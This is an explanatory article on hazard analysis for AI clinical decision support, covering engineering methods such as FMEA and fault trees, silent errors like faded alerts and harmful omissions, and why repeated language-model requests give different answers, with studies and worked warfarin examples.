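# Hazard analysis for silent, non-reproducible errors in AI clinical decision support

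## What hazard analysis is and how AI advice reaches a patient

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could harm people. Engineers do it before a system enters service and repeat it while the system is in use, aiming to find the causes of harm before anyone is hurt. The practice developed in the missile, aerospace and nuclear industries, and medicine adopted it later. In radiotherapy, where a miscalculated beam can injure a patient, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a task group on hazard analysis in 2003. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found 62 published analyses that met their criteria. Software that advises clinicians seems to get less hazard analysis. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, studied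 such software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They found no sign of an effective hazard analysis by the vendor of the department's record system, and no government rule that seemed to require one.

### Software that advises clinicians

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. It has existed for more than forty years. By 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic records with some form of CDS, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

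Most CDS consists of fixed rules. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and a doctor orders penicillin, a warning appears. Other rules flag drug interactions, fill in a usual dose, or remind a surgeon to order clot prevention after a joint replacement. A programmer wrote each rule, so anyone with access to it can work out what it will do for a given patient.

Risk scores express a patient's risk as a number. A sepsis score, for example, uses vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance that a patient has, or will soon develop, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. Doctors can add up some scores by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the relation between inputs and output from many past cases rather than from a rule someone wrote. A hospital can measure how often a learned score was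 right across a thousand patients, but it usually cannot tell from inspecting the model whether the score is right for a particular patient.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, have again widened the range of what decision support can do. They can summarise a record, propose diagnoses or draft a treatment plan. Their output is free text, so it can be wrong in too many ways to list briefly. A draft may give a bad dose, include a finding that the patient never had, or omit an important warning. The same request may also produce different advice the next time.

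### Fault, error, failure, hazard and harm

Engineers distinguish between several words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the differences, an AI tool suggests doses of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, and too little allows clots that cause strokes. Doctors adjust the dose using a blood test called the INR, which rises as clotting slows and should be between 2 and 3 for most patients.

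The hospital laboratory starts filing INR results under a new code, but the software that gathers data for the tool still looks for the old one. This mismatch is a *fault*. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and calls it dormant until it produces one. This fault stays dormant until a patient has a new test. The new INR is 3.4, but the tool still holds last month's 1.6 as the current value. That wrong value inside the system is an *error*. The tool uses it to calculate that the patient needs more warfarin, and suggests a higher dose. This is a *failure*, the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure; if the old and new results had happened to be equal, the suggestion would have been correct.

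The clinician approves, and the patient goes home on the higher dose with no blood test due for a month. This is now a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions, such as a fall or a course of an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The *harm* is the bleed, if it happens. Medical device manufacturers use slightly different terms, since ISO (2019), the international standards body, defines a hazard as any potential source of harm and uses the term "hazardous situation" once someone is exposed to it.

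People who work in medicine and machine learning usually call a wrong output an error, and the phrases "silent error" and "non-reproducible error" follow that usage, though Avižienis and colleagues would class both as failures. They define a fault as an "adjudged" cause, so identifying one takes judgment. That judgment is easy for the laboratory code. When a learned model receives the right INR and still suggests the wrong dose, one engineer may blame the training data, another the choice of inputs, and a third may reply that every model is wrong some of the time. Avižienis and colleagues allow for such cases, because under their definition a service also fails when it meets a specification that described the system's function inadequately.

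### Three methods and where they came from

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists how each part of a system or step of a process could fail, follows the effects upwards, and rates each failure to decide which to deal with first. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* traces the method to a US military procedure of 1949. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation, and that some credit Ford with inventing the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. FMEA is the usual choice in radiotherapy, where Hindmarsh and colleagues found it in 75% of the studies they reviewed.

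A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one event that must not happen, identifies its possible causes, then identifies the causes of each of those, joining them with AND gates (all of them are needed) and OR gates (any one is enough). Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* traces the technique to Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962. Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns as its inventors, around 1961. In both accounts, it was first used on the Minuteman nuclear missile.

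A fault tree with probabilities attached to the causes yields a probability for the event at the top. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts home safely. Because of this result, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, relying instead on FMEA and other methods that required no overall probability.

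System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the three methods. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described it in a 2018 handbook. The analyst treats safety as a control problem and examines who or what controls each process, what information comes back, and which decisions would be dangerous in which circumstances. In this view, an accident can happen even when no part is broken. Only 10% of the radiotherapy studies used STPA.

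### What FMEA and fault trees take over from hardware

Engineers developed the two older methods for relays, valves and engines, and the methods still rely on assumptions that suit hardware. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), long a standard reference for FMEA, excluded software.

One assumption is that a part either works or is broken. Before an FMEA began, the contractor had to define failure for each item by performance parameters and allowable limits. A valve, for example, might have to open within two seconds. Fault-tree analysts also prefer sharply defined events, and a half-open valve is hard to represent. Both methods do cover less clear-cut faults. The 1980 procedure had analysts check every item for intermittent operation and degraded output, and fault trees can include a relay that closes properly but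 on a command that should never have reached it. Even for these faults, someone could specify the correct behaviour in advance.

Nobody can write down that limit in general terms for a warfarin suggestion. Six milligrams a day may suit one patient and endanger another of the same age and weight, and two competent doctors may disagree about a third patient. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as the first difficulty. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The wrong action follows although no single component appears to have failed. They argue that FMEA and related methods still apply once engineers rethink terms such as "repair", which for a model may mean retraining.

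The methods also assume that a failure has a stable cause and a rate that engineers can measure. Boeing took these rates from laboratory tests and the operating histories of similar equipment. If a component fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 1,000. The rate could vary. Boeing's analysts knew that an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and they drew a profile of the rate from engine start to shutdown. They still assumed that the rate depends on a few conditions that engineers can name, and that the next engine of a given type will behave much like the last.

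A learned model's error rate depends on which patients the hospital treats, how staff write their notes, and which version of the model the vendor is running. Any of these can change without the hospital altering the tool. Often the error rate can't be calculated at all. Pan and colleagues point out that operators of AI systems rarely record exposure, the number of times a system was used. Without that number, a hospital with ten reports of bad advice can't tell whether they came from a hundred suggestions or a million.

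Finally, the methods assume that somebody will notice a failure. The Department of Defense defined a failure mode as "the manner by which a failure is observed". Analysts had to state how an operator or a maintenance crew would discover each one. If a failure was undetectable, the analyst had to look for a second failure that could combine with it to cause a disaster. Boeing's analysts estimated an "effective fault duration", the time a failed part stays in the system before somebody finds and corrects it.

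Both devices work because a broken pump stays broken, so an inspection next month will find it. A bad dose suggestion may leave only a plausible number in the record, and the tool's next suggestion may be good. Of the three assumptions, this is probably the one that fits AI advice least well, because a hospital cannot count wrong outputs that it cannot detect.

### From the record to the patient

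An AI suggestion reaches a patient through several steps, starting with the patient's record, which is always incomplete. For example, the record shows the warfarin a doctor prescribed, but not the tablets the patient forgot to take or the aspirin they bought at a supermarket.

Software then selects the model's inputs, such as the last three INR results, the current dose and the list of other drugs. The model cannot use anything the software leaves out. It turns these inputs into an output, such as a proposal to raise the weekly dose from 35 to 40 milligrams. The screen shows this output, with or without reasons, next to everything else the clinician has to read that morning.

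The clinician approves the proposal, changes it or rejects it. If the clinician approves it, an order goes to a pharmacist, who dispenses the tablets, and the patient takes some or all of them. The patient's INR changes over the following days. A bleed or a clot may occur weeks later, and the patient may go to a different hospital, which has no reason to tell the first one. Even if the first hospital learns of the event, the dose is only one possible cause, along with diet, other illnesses and chance.

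A mistake can enter at any of these steps, and a later step can catch it before it harms the patient. A pharmacist may query the dose, or an early blood test may reveal the problem in time. The number of injured patients therefore can't be worked out from the number of wrong outputs alone, or the reverse. The blood test results and bleeds entered in the patient's record also become input for the next suggestion, and may later be used to train the next model.

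### An example with numbers

A second invented case puts figures on this path. They are illustrative: nobody measured them, and they describe no real product or hospital. An AI tool suggests changes to patients' anticoagulant doses. It makes 20,000 suggestions a year, and a clinician must approve each one before it takes effect. One suggestion in 500 is dangerously wrong, in the sense that a patient who followed it would run a serious risk of a bleed or a clot. On average, then, the tool makes

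20,000 × 1/500 = 40

dangerous suggestions a year, or roughly one every nine days. If twenty clinicians share the reviewing equally, each of them sees 1,000 suggestions a year, and two of those are dangerous.

The figure of 40 counts dangerous suggestions, some of which may never harm a patient. Let *a* be the share of dangerous suggestions that clinicians approve, and *h* the share of those approved suggestions that end in harm. The expected number of harmful events a year is then 40 × *a* × *h*. The tool's developer can influence the number of dangerous suggestions. The value of *a* depends on how well clinicians review, and *h* depends on the patients and on any checks after approval. To estimate harm, a hospital therefore needs to know *a* and *h* as well as the tool's accuracy.

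An average of 1 in 500 can also hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose that all 40 dangerous suggestions concern patients with kidney disease, and that these patients account for 1,000 of the 20,000 suggestions. The rate is then 1 in 25 for them and zero for everyone else. A second hospital with the same tool and twice the proportion of kidney patients would see about 80 dangerous suggestions a year instead of 40.

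## Errors that give no sign of malfunction

None of the 40 dangerous suggestions in the anticoagulant example would set off an alarm. Each is a silent error, meaning a wrong or missing output that produces no signal of malfunction when it occurs. But alarms are only one way to discover errors, and an error that one person cannot see may be obvious to another.

### Silent to whom, and for how long

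In the warfarin case with the changed laboratory code, the clinician who approved the higher dose saw an ordinary suggestion. Anyone who had compared the laboratory system with the tool's inputs would have seen that the INR values differed. A month later, the patient's next blood test might show an INR that was far too high. The clinic would know something was wrong, but not that the tool had caused it.

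Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, puts this dependence on the observer into a formula. Let *M* be the set of measurements that people have in place on a system, such as error counts, response times and accuracy tests. Each has a normal range, the values it shows when the system works. For a failing state *s*,

δ(*s*, *M*) = 1 if at least one measurement in *M* falls outside its normal range, and 0 if none does.

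A failure with δ = 0 is silent relative to *M*, so adding a measurement can make the same failure detectable. Bajaj calls silence "incidental" if a suitable measurement was possible but nobody had installed it, and "structural" if no use of the available signals could have revealed the failure. The silence of the laboratory code mismatch is incidental, since a daily comparison of the two systems would reveal the mismatch. If a dose is wrong because the patient takes supermarket aspirin, the silence is structural for any check that reads only the record, because the record looks the same as that of a patient who takes none.

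An error's silent period lasts from the first wrong or missing output until someone who can act on it learns of it. Rating an error as "detectable" in an FMEA is of little use unless the analyst specifies who should detect it and within what time.

### Four kinds of silent error

The most familiar error of this kind is a plausible wrong output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on an advice tool built on GPT-4o and used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations afterwards and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the clinician had adopted the advice fully or partly in the final notes. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. Any local clinician would have noticed some of the tool's mistakes, such as reading "FGC", short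 for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Other mistakes were subtler, such as flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although blood oxygen runs lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Language models can also make an obvious fault silent. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a non-medical personal assistant that runs scheduled jobs and sends its owner news digests. A malformed character broke one of its requests, and the error messages ended up in a file meant for news items. A language model then read the file and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened. Older software would probably have crashed or printed the error code.

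An omission is harder to spot than a false statement, because a reader can check every sentence of a treatment plan, find each one correct and still not notice that a necessary blood test is missing. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that general physicians had sent to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could have caused severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

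When an alert stops firing, the clinician has no text to check. The screen shows no warning, just as it would for a patient who needs none.

The fourth kind is a gradual loss of accuracy that shows only in aggregate. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration. The share of its positive predictions that were correct fell over time. This is one of several ways a deployed model can become less suited to its patients. Individual users would find such a change hard to notice. If the error rate in the anticoagulant example doubled to 1 in 250, the hospital would receive 80 dangerous suggestions a year instead of 40, but each of its twenty clinicians would receive, on average, only four instead of two. Even at the old rate, if the errors fall at random, about one clinician in seven gets four or more in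 a given year. So even a clinician who recognised every dangerous suggestion would have little reason to think the tool had changed.

### The alert that faded

Silent errors occurred in clinical decision support before it used machine learning. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures in the rule-based alerts of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own record system, so the team could read the source code, go through the alert logs and interview the developers.

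One rule concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often disturbs the thyroid. The software suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, so it kept checking for 40.

The code change had no effect at first. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them, and new patients would not have triggered it for a year anyway. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as some of the old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013 while demonstrating the record system, when the alert chosen as an example did not appear. Staff corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed.

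To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a linear model to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and lower counts on weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the faulty period, but the logs contained 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. Fewer patients than that were affected, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The team did not try to count missed cases of thyroid disease.

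After finding one silent failure by luck, the team plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts to look for others. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had malfunctioned for 850 days, while the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. Someone had added conditions for the child's gender and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident. Neither condition had a value to match, so the software always treated both as false and the reminder could not fire. The manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They estimated that 176,708 alerts had been lost.

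Users reported the two remaining failures almost at once because both produced superfluous alerts, which annoy people in a way that missing alerts do not. In one, after a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed reminders for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other, a fault in a drug classification service led the software to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking them. Finding the cause took several weeks, but everyone knew there was a problem.

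The team then surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four said they had found malfunctions through user reports, nine through ongoing tests and six through reviews of performance data. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

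The sample was small and, as the team acknowledged, not representative. People with a malfunction to report may also have been more likely to respond. The figures on detection need particular care because hospitals that rely on user reports will mostly find the faults that users can see.

Later work suggests that Boston was not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including changed codes and software upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine cases of false or missing alerts from various hospitals and clinics.

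### Right diagnosis, unsafe decisions

There is no written rule for checking the advice a language model gives over a whole hospital stay, and many evaluations look only at whether the model reaches the right diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures what those evaluations miss.

The researchers replayed 300 recorded cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the findings available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds, from a pool of ten, scored every decision in a sample of the replays, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if following it could foreseeably have led to moderate or severe harm.

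For heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for admissions from a US hospital database and 39.6% for a public set of short teaching cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese replays, and 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. Physicians most often faulted a system for omitting a time-critical action, and omissions were also the leading problem in the NOHARM benchmark. The second most common fault was settling on a diagnosis too early.

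The three percentages are not directly comparable. One bad decision makes a whole replay count as a failure, so longer cases have more chances to fail. The US cases averaged 5.8 decision points, the Chinese cases 4.8 and the teaching cases 2.7, and the percentages rank in the same order. The set of AI systems also differed, because data rules prohibited using GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model on the US records.

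No patient received any of this advice, so the harm is potential, and the raters often disagreed about it. In a pilot, all ten annotators judged the same 50 errors. Their kappa for whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model acting as judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the physicians' standard. Another panel might well have produced a figure quite different from 55.2%.

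Despite this uncertainty, a score for the final diagnosis cannot reflect a dangerous recommendation on the second day if the diagnosis on the last day is right. These errors were silent in the sense that the score did not detect them, though a physician who read the replay decision by decision could find many of them.

### What collections of silent errors leave out

Bajaj gathered 36 publicly documented AI incidents from court papers, regulators' files, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent. In these cases no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

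The collection extends well beyond medicine. It includes a New York lawyer's filing of a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had invented, and the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software rather than a learned model. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent; a second rater checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, a type Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that type, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent.

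Incidents usually enter such a collection after someone has traced serious harm to the software, and this selection matters more than the labels. Faults that engineers notice and repair within the hour rarely reach a court, so obvious failures are probably under-represented. Silent errors that nobody has yet discovered are missing. These two gaps bias the 53% figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so the figure applies only to this collection, not to AI systems in general.

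Figures for how long errors stay silent have the same problem. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent incidents in the personal assistant, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and finding it odd, while more than 4,000 automated tests missed most of them. As Wu points out, the list includes only failures that had been discovered, so the true range may extend much longer.

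A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 silent errors begin at an even pace over one year, and that half are discovered after one month and the other half after three years. A researcher who counts the discovered errors at the end of the year finds about 46, all from the one-month group, and reports that errors stay silent for one month on average. The true average is 18.5 months. A count like this at the end of 2012 would have missed the amiodarone alert, whose fault was three years old and still undetected.

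Official reports of device problems have this weakness too, because someone has to notice a problem before reporting it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that such reports lack exposure counts and rarely separate the AI's role in a problem from that of hardware, workflow and users.

The remedy is to examine outputs that nobody has complained about, as the Boston team did when it plotted every alert and as Agweyu and colleagues did when they reviewed clinic records. However, reviewers can find only the errors they can recognise from the record, which does not include the aspirin the patient bought at a supermarket.

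### A correct warning that nobody reads

Suppose the warfarin tool correctly warns that a patient's new antibiotic will strengthen the drug's effect, but nobody reads the warning and the patient bleeds. By the definition above, the tool has made no silent error, because its output was neither wrong nor missing. The failure happened afterward, when no clinician read the warning, and it can also be silent. Unless the software records who opened the warning, the hospital has no sign that anyone missed it.

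Clinicians do not always follow sound warnings. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial from 2026, experts reviewed 1,000 "red" alerts, which appeared when a language model classed a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. The experts rated 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 of the 1,000. Even if those 232 included all of the other 82 alerts, clinicians did not follow at least 150 sound ones. It is unclear from these figures how often they had read the alert and disagreed. Repetition probably plays a part, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the same notifications recur. A malfunction that produces many false alerts may therefore also lead staff to miss correct ones.

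The case is different when the unread warning is about the tool itself. A component of Wu's assistant failed to find a settings file and ran without its usual filter for five days. It logged a message about this, but nobody read it. Wu counts the incident as silent because the test there is whether an error signal reaches a human in a form that person can act on. If the test were only whether the software produced a signal, the error would count as loud. The two descriptions are compatible because the error was silent to the owner but visible in the log. Somebody needed to read the log to catch this error, whereas an error that leaves no trace requires a new measurement.

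## Errors that do not recur when the request is repeated

A clinician who doubts a dose suggestion can send the same request again. If a warfarin tool proposes 40 milligrams a week the first time and 35 the second, the clinician learns that the tool's answers vary, but not which dose is right. Clinicians usually send the request only once, and the first answer goes into the record. If that dose was wrong, an engineer who tests the tool a week later may get the correct dose and find nothing wrong with the tool.

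A non-reproducible error might not recur when someone sends the same request again. The rule-based alerts in Boston, by contrast, failed consistently. The amiodarone rule checked for an outdated drug code and missed the same patients every time, so anyone who had found the fault could demonstrate it at will.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its two main terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Repeatability is the agreement between outputs under identical conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement between outputs when conditions differ in stated ways, such as a different user, server or day. A tool can be repeatable without being reproducible. For example, it may give the same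 answer all morning on one computer and a different answer on another.

A hospital that uses a vendor's model will find it hard to guarantee identical conditions when it repeats a request, because it controls little more than the request itself. If the vendor's server is busier the second time, the conditions have changed and the hospital can't tell. A hospital that reports a repeatability test should therefore say what it held fixed.

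Repeatability and reproducibility do not measure correctness. Shyr and colleagues ran three older language models 100 times per prompt on 518 exam-style questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, and found that neither property correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *v* has the score *z*(*v*), its probability at temperature *T* is

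*p*(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*u*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, "40" with a score of 2 and "35" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At 0.5 they are 88% and 12%, and at 0.2 they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one unusual draw early on can change everything that follows.

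The formula doesn't work at zero, so "temperature zero" means by convention that the software always takes the token with the highest score. That removes the random draw, but the same request still often produces different text because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, since 1004 rounds down both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, since 1008 rounds up.

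*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces differing answers to the same request mainly to changes in batch size. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs), which finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server. To keep the processor busy, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores in a batch of three than in a batch of 200, even though rerunning either batch exactly would give identical results. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their order, and the texts diverge from there.

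To measure the effect, the company sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

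This first divergence was harmless because Queens is part of New York City. However, the same mechanism can change the output wherever the two leading scores nearly tie, and those could be the scores for two different doses.

Researchers can easily mistake a model's output for output generated at temperature zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) attributes all the variation between five repeated trials on clinical notes to the vendor's infrastructure. But one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept the temperature setting, so random sampling may also have contributed.

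Retrieval is another source of variation. Many tools first search a collection of guidelines or notes and add the best-matching passages to the request. To save time, the search software often uses an approximate index, which finds most of the closest matches without comparing every passage. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, rebuilt such indexes from the same material. Loading the passages in reverse order left one index's top six results unchanged for only 5 of 33 questions. Rebuilding another index in the original order changed its results for 3 of the 33. When the retrieved passages differ, the model in effect receives a different request, even if the clinician typed the same words.

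Vendors also change their models, sometimes under the same name. Suzuki cites October 2026 release notes in which Google announced that requests for one Gemini model would automatically go to its successor. A hospital that missed the notice would see no change in its own settings. Answers can also vary with how a user reaches the model. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), GPT-5.3's answers to health questions differed in length by more than 100 words between some modes of access.

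Finally, the patient's record may have changed between the two requests. If a new laboratory result arrives, "the last three INR results" will refer to a different set. A nurse may also correct a weight, or a doctor may add a note. The second answer may then correctly differ from the first. Unless the hospital kept the exact inputs, nobody can later distinguish this cause from the others, which complicates any attempt to replay an incident.

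### A test of fourteen commercial deployments

Suzuki measured how much of this variation reaches a paying customer. The model had to judge whether public FDA documents showed that a blood glucose meter met a given requirement. It had to answer Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine, give a reason, and quote its evidence. The study involved no patients, but like much clinical advice, the output combined a conclusion, a reason and evidence from a long record.

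The study tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through the developer's standard service and through a cloud platform, for a total of 14 deployments. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts of 12,000 to 500,000 characters, repeating each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days in October 2026. The repeated requests were identical to the byte, with the temperature set to zero wherever the service accepted it.

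Every deployment returned different text for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. Ten of those changed a label within a single day, and the other two only between days. The table shows Suzuki's first-day counts of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs were not all the same. Each cell gives the count for the developer's standard service, then the count for the cloud platform.

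| Model | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |

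In five runs of the same prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 assessed whether a manufacturer had tested at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. It answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another, and "Cannot determine" in the other three. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers cited different studies from the same document.

Most changes were less stark. Of the 101 changes across the label columns, 81 involved at least one run that had answered "Cannot determine". Some of the rest were not changes in judgment, because 39 calls to the OpenAI models over the two days reached the length limit without a usable answer, and Suzuki counted each of those as a difference.

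The cited passages changed more often than the label when a request was repeated. With Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service, the passages changed on 23 prompts and the label on 11. Two reviewers could therefore see the same label supported by different passages, and one might accept it while the other rejects it.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and the four Google deployments accept it but ignore it. Through Anthropic's service, Haiku's label still changed on four prompts and its full text varied on 31. Through Amazon's platform, the same version's label changed on none and its full text varied on two. Suzuki could not see inside either service and does not attribute the difference to a cause. Because results for the same version differed between services, the model's name alone does not fully identify what a hospital tested.

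Newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Suzuki reduced this reasoning to the minimum in the eight deployments that allowed it, and label changes became more frequent in seven of them, even though less reasoning text gives fewer chances to diverge. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's service, the number of affected prompts rose from 14 to 42. Much shorter prompts did not generally solve the problem either, as nine of the 14 deployments still varied their text on at least 48 of 49.

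Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels never varied within a day, but on one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed from the first day to the second. The model's name had not changed. A test confined to one day would have missed this.

These measurements don't explain why outputs vary. To investigate the cause, Suzuki ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server and sent it the 70 prompts five times each, with eight senders running at once. With batch invariance switched on, all 350 outputs were identical. With it off and everything else equal, the text varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. Batching can therefore change a conclusion as well as its wording. Batch invariance lengthened the run from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes, or 18%, and one of the three models Suzuki tried could not run with it.

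Suzuki works for a company that sells the deterministic system described in the same paper, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced that system's results. The findings on commercial deployments are easier to check, since the documents are public and anyone can buy access to the models. These findings probably understate the variation, because five runs can miss it. If each run had a 45% chance of departing from the usual label, all five would still give the usual label about one time in twenty, so a zero in the table means only that Suzuki saw no change.

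### Changes of wording and changes of advice

Many differences between runs are only differences in wording. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five small models 100 consumer health questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. Between 76% and 99% of the answers had unique wording, depending on the model and the set of questions, but the average similarity in meaning between repeats was 0.94 to 0.97, with a maximum possible score of 1. For example, one model's ten explanations of a rare clotting disorder were all worded differently but said nearly the same thing.

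A high similarity score doesn't prove that the advice stayed the same. Buskila warns that such scores have a high baseline. In the study, for example, every model scored about 0.84 or 0.85 when the same measure was used to compare its answers with reference answers, although another language model, acting as judge, rated the models' answer quality from 0.45 to 0.76. Two treatment plans that differ only in that one says "35" and the other says "40" would probably score as almost identical.

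In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three models twice in July 2026, about ten days apart. Physicians who did not know which model had written the answers judged each pair. Two answers counted as consistent, even if worded differently, unless they differed in urgency, treatment or medication advice in a way that could change what the patient did.

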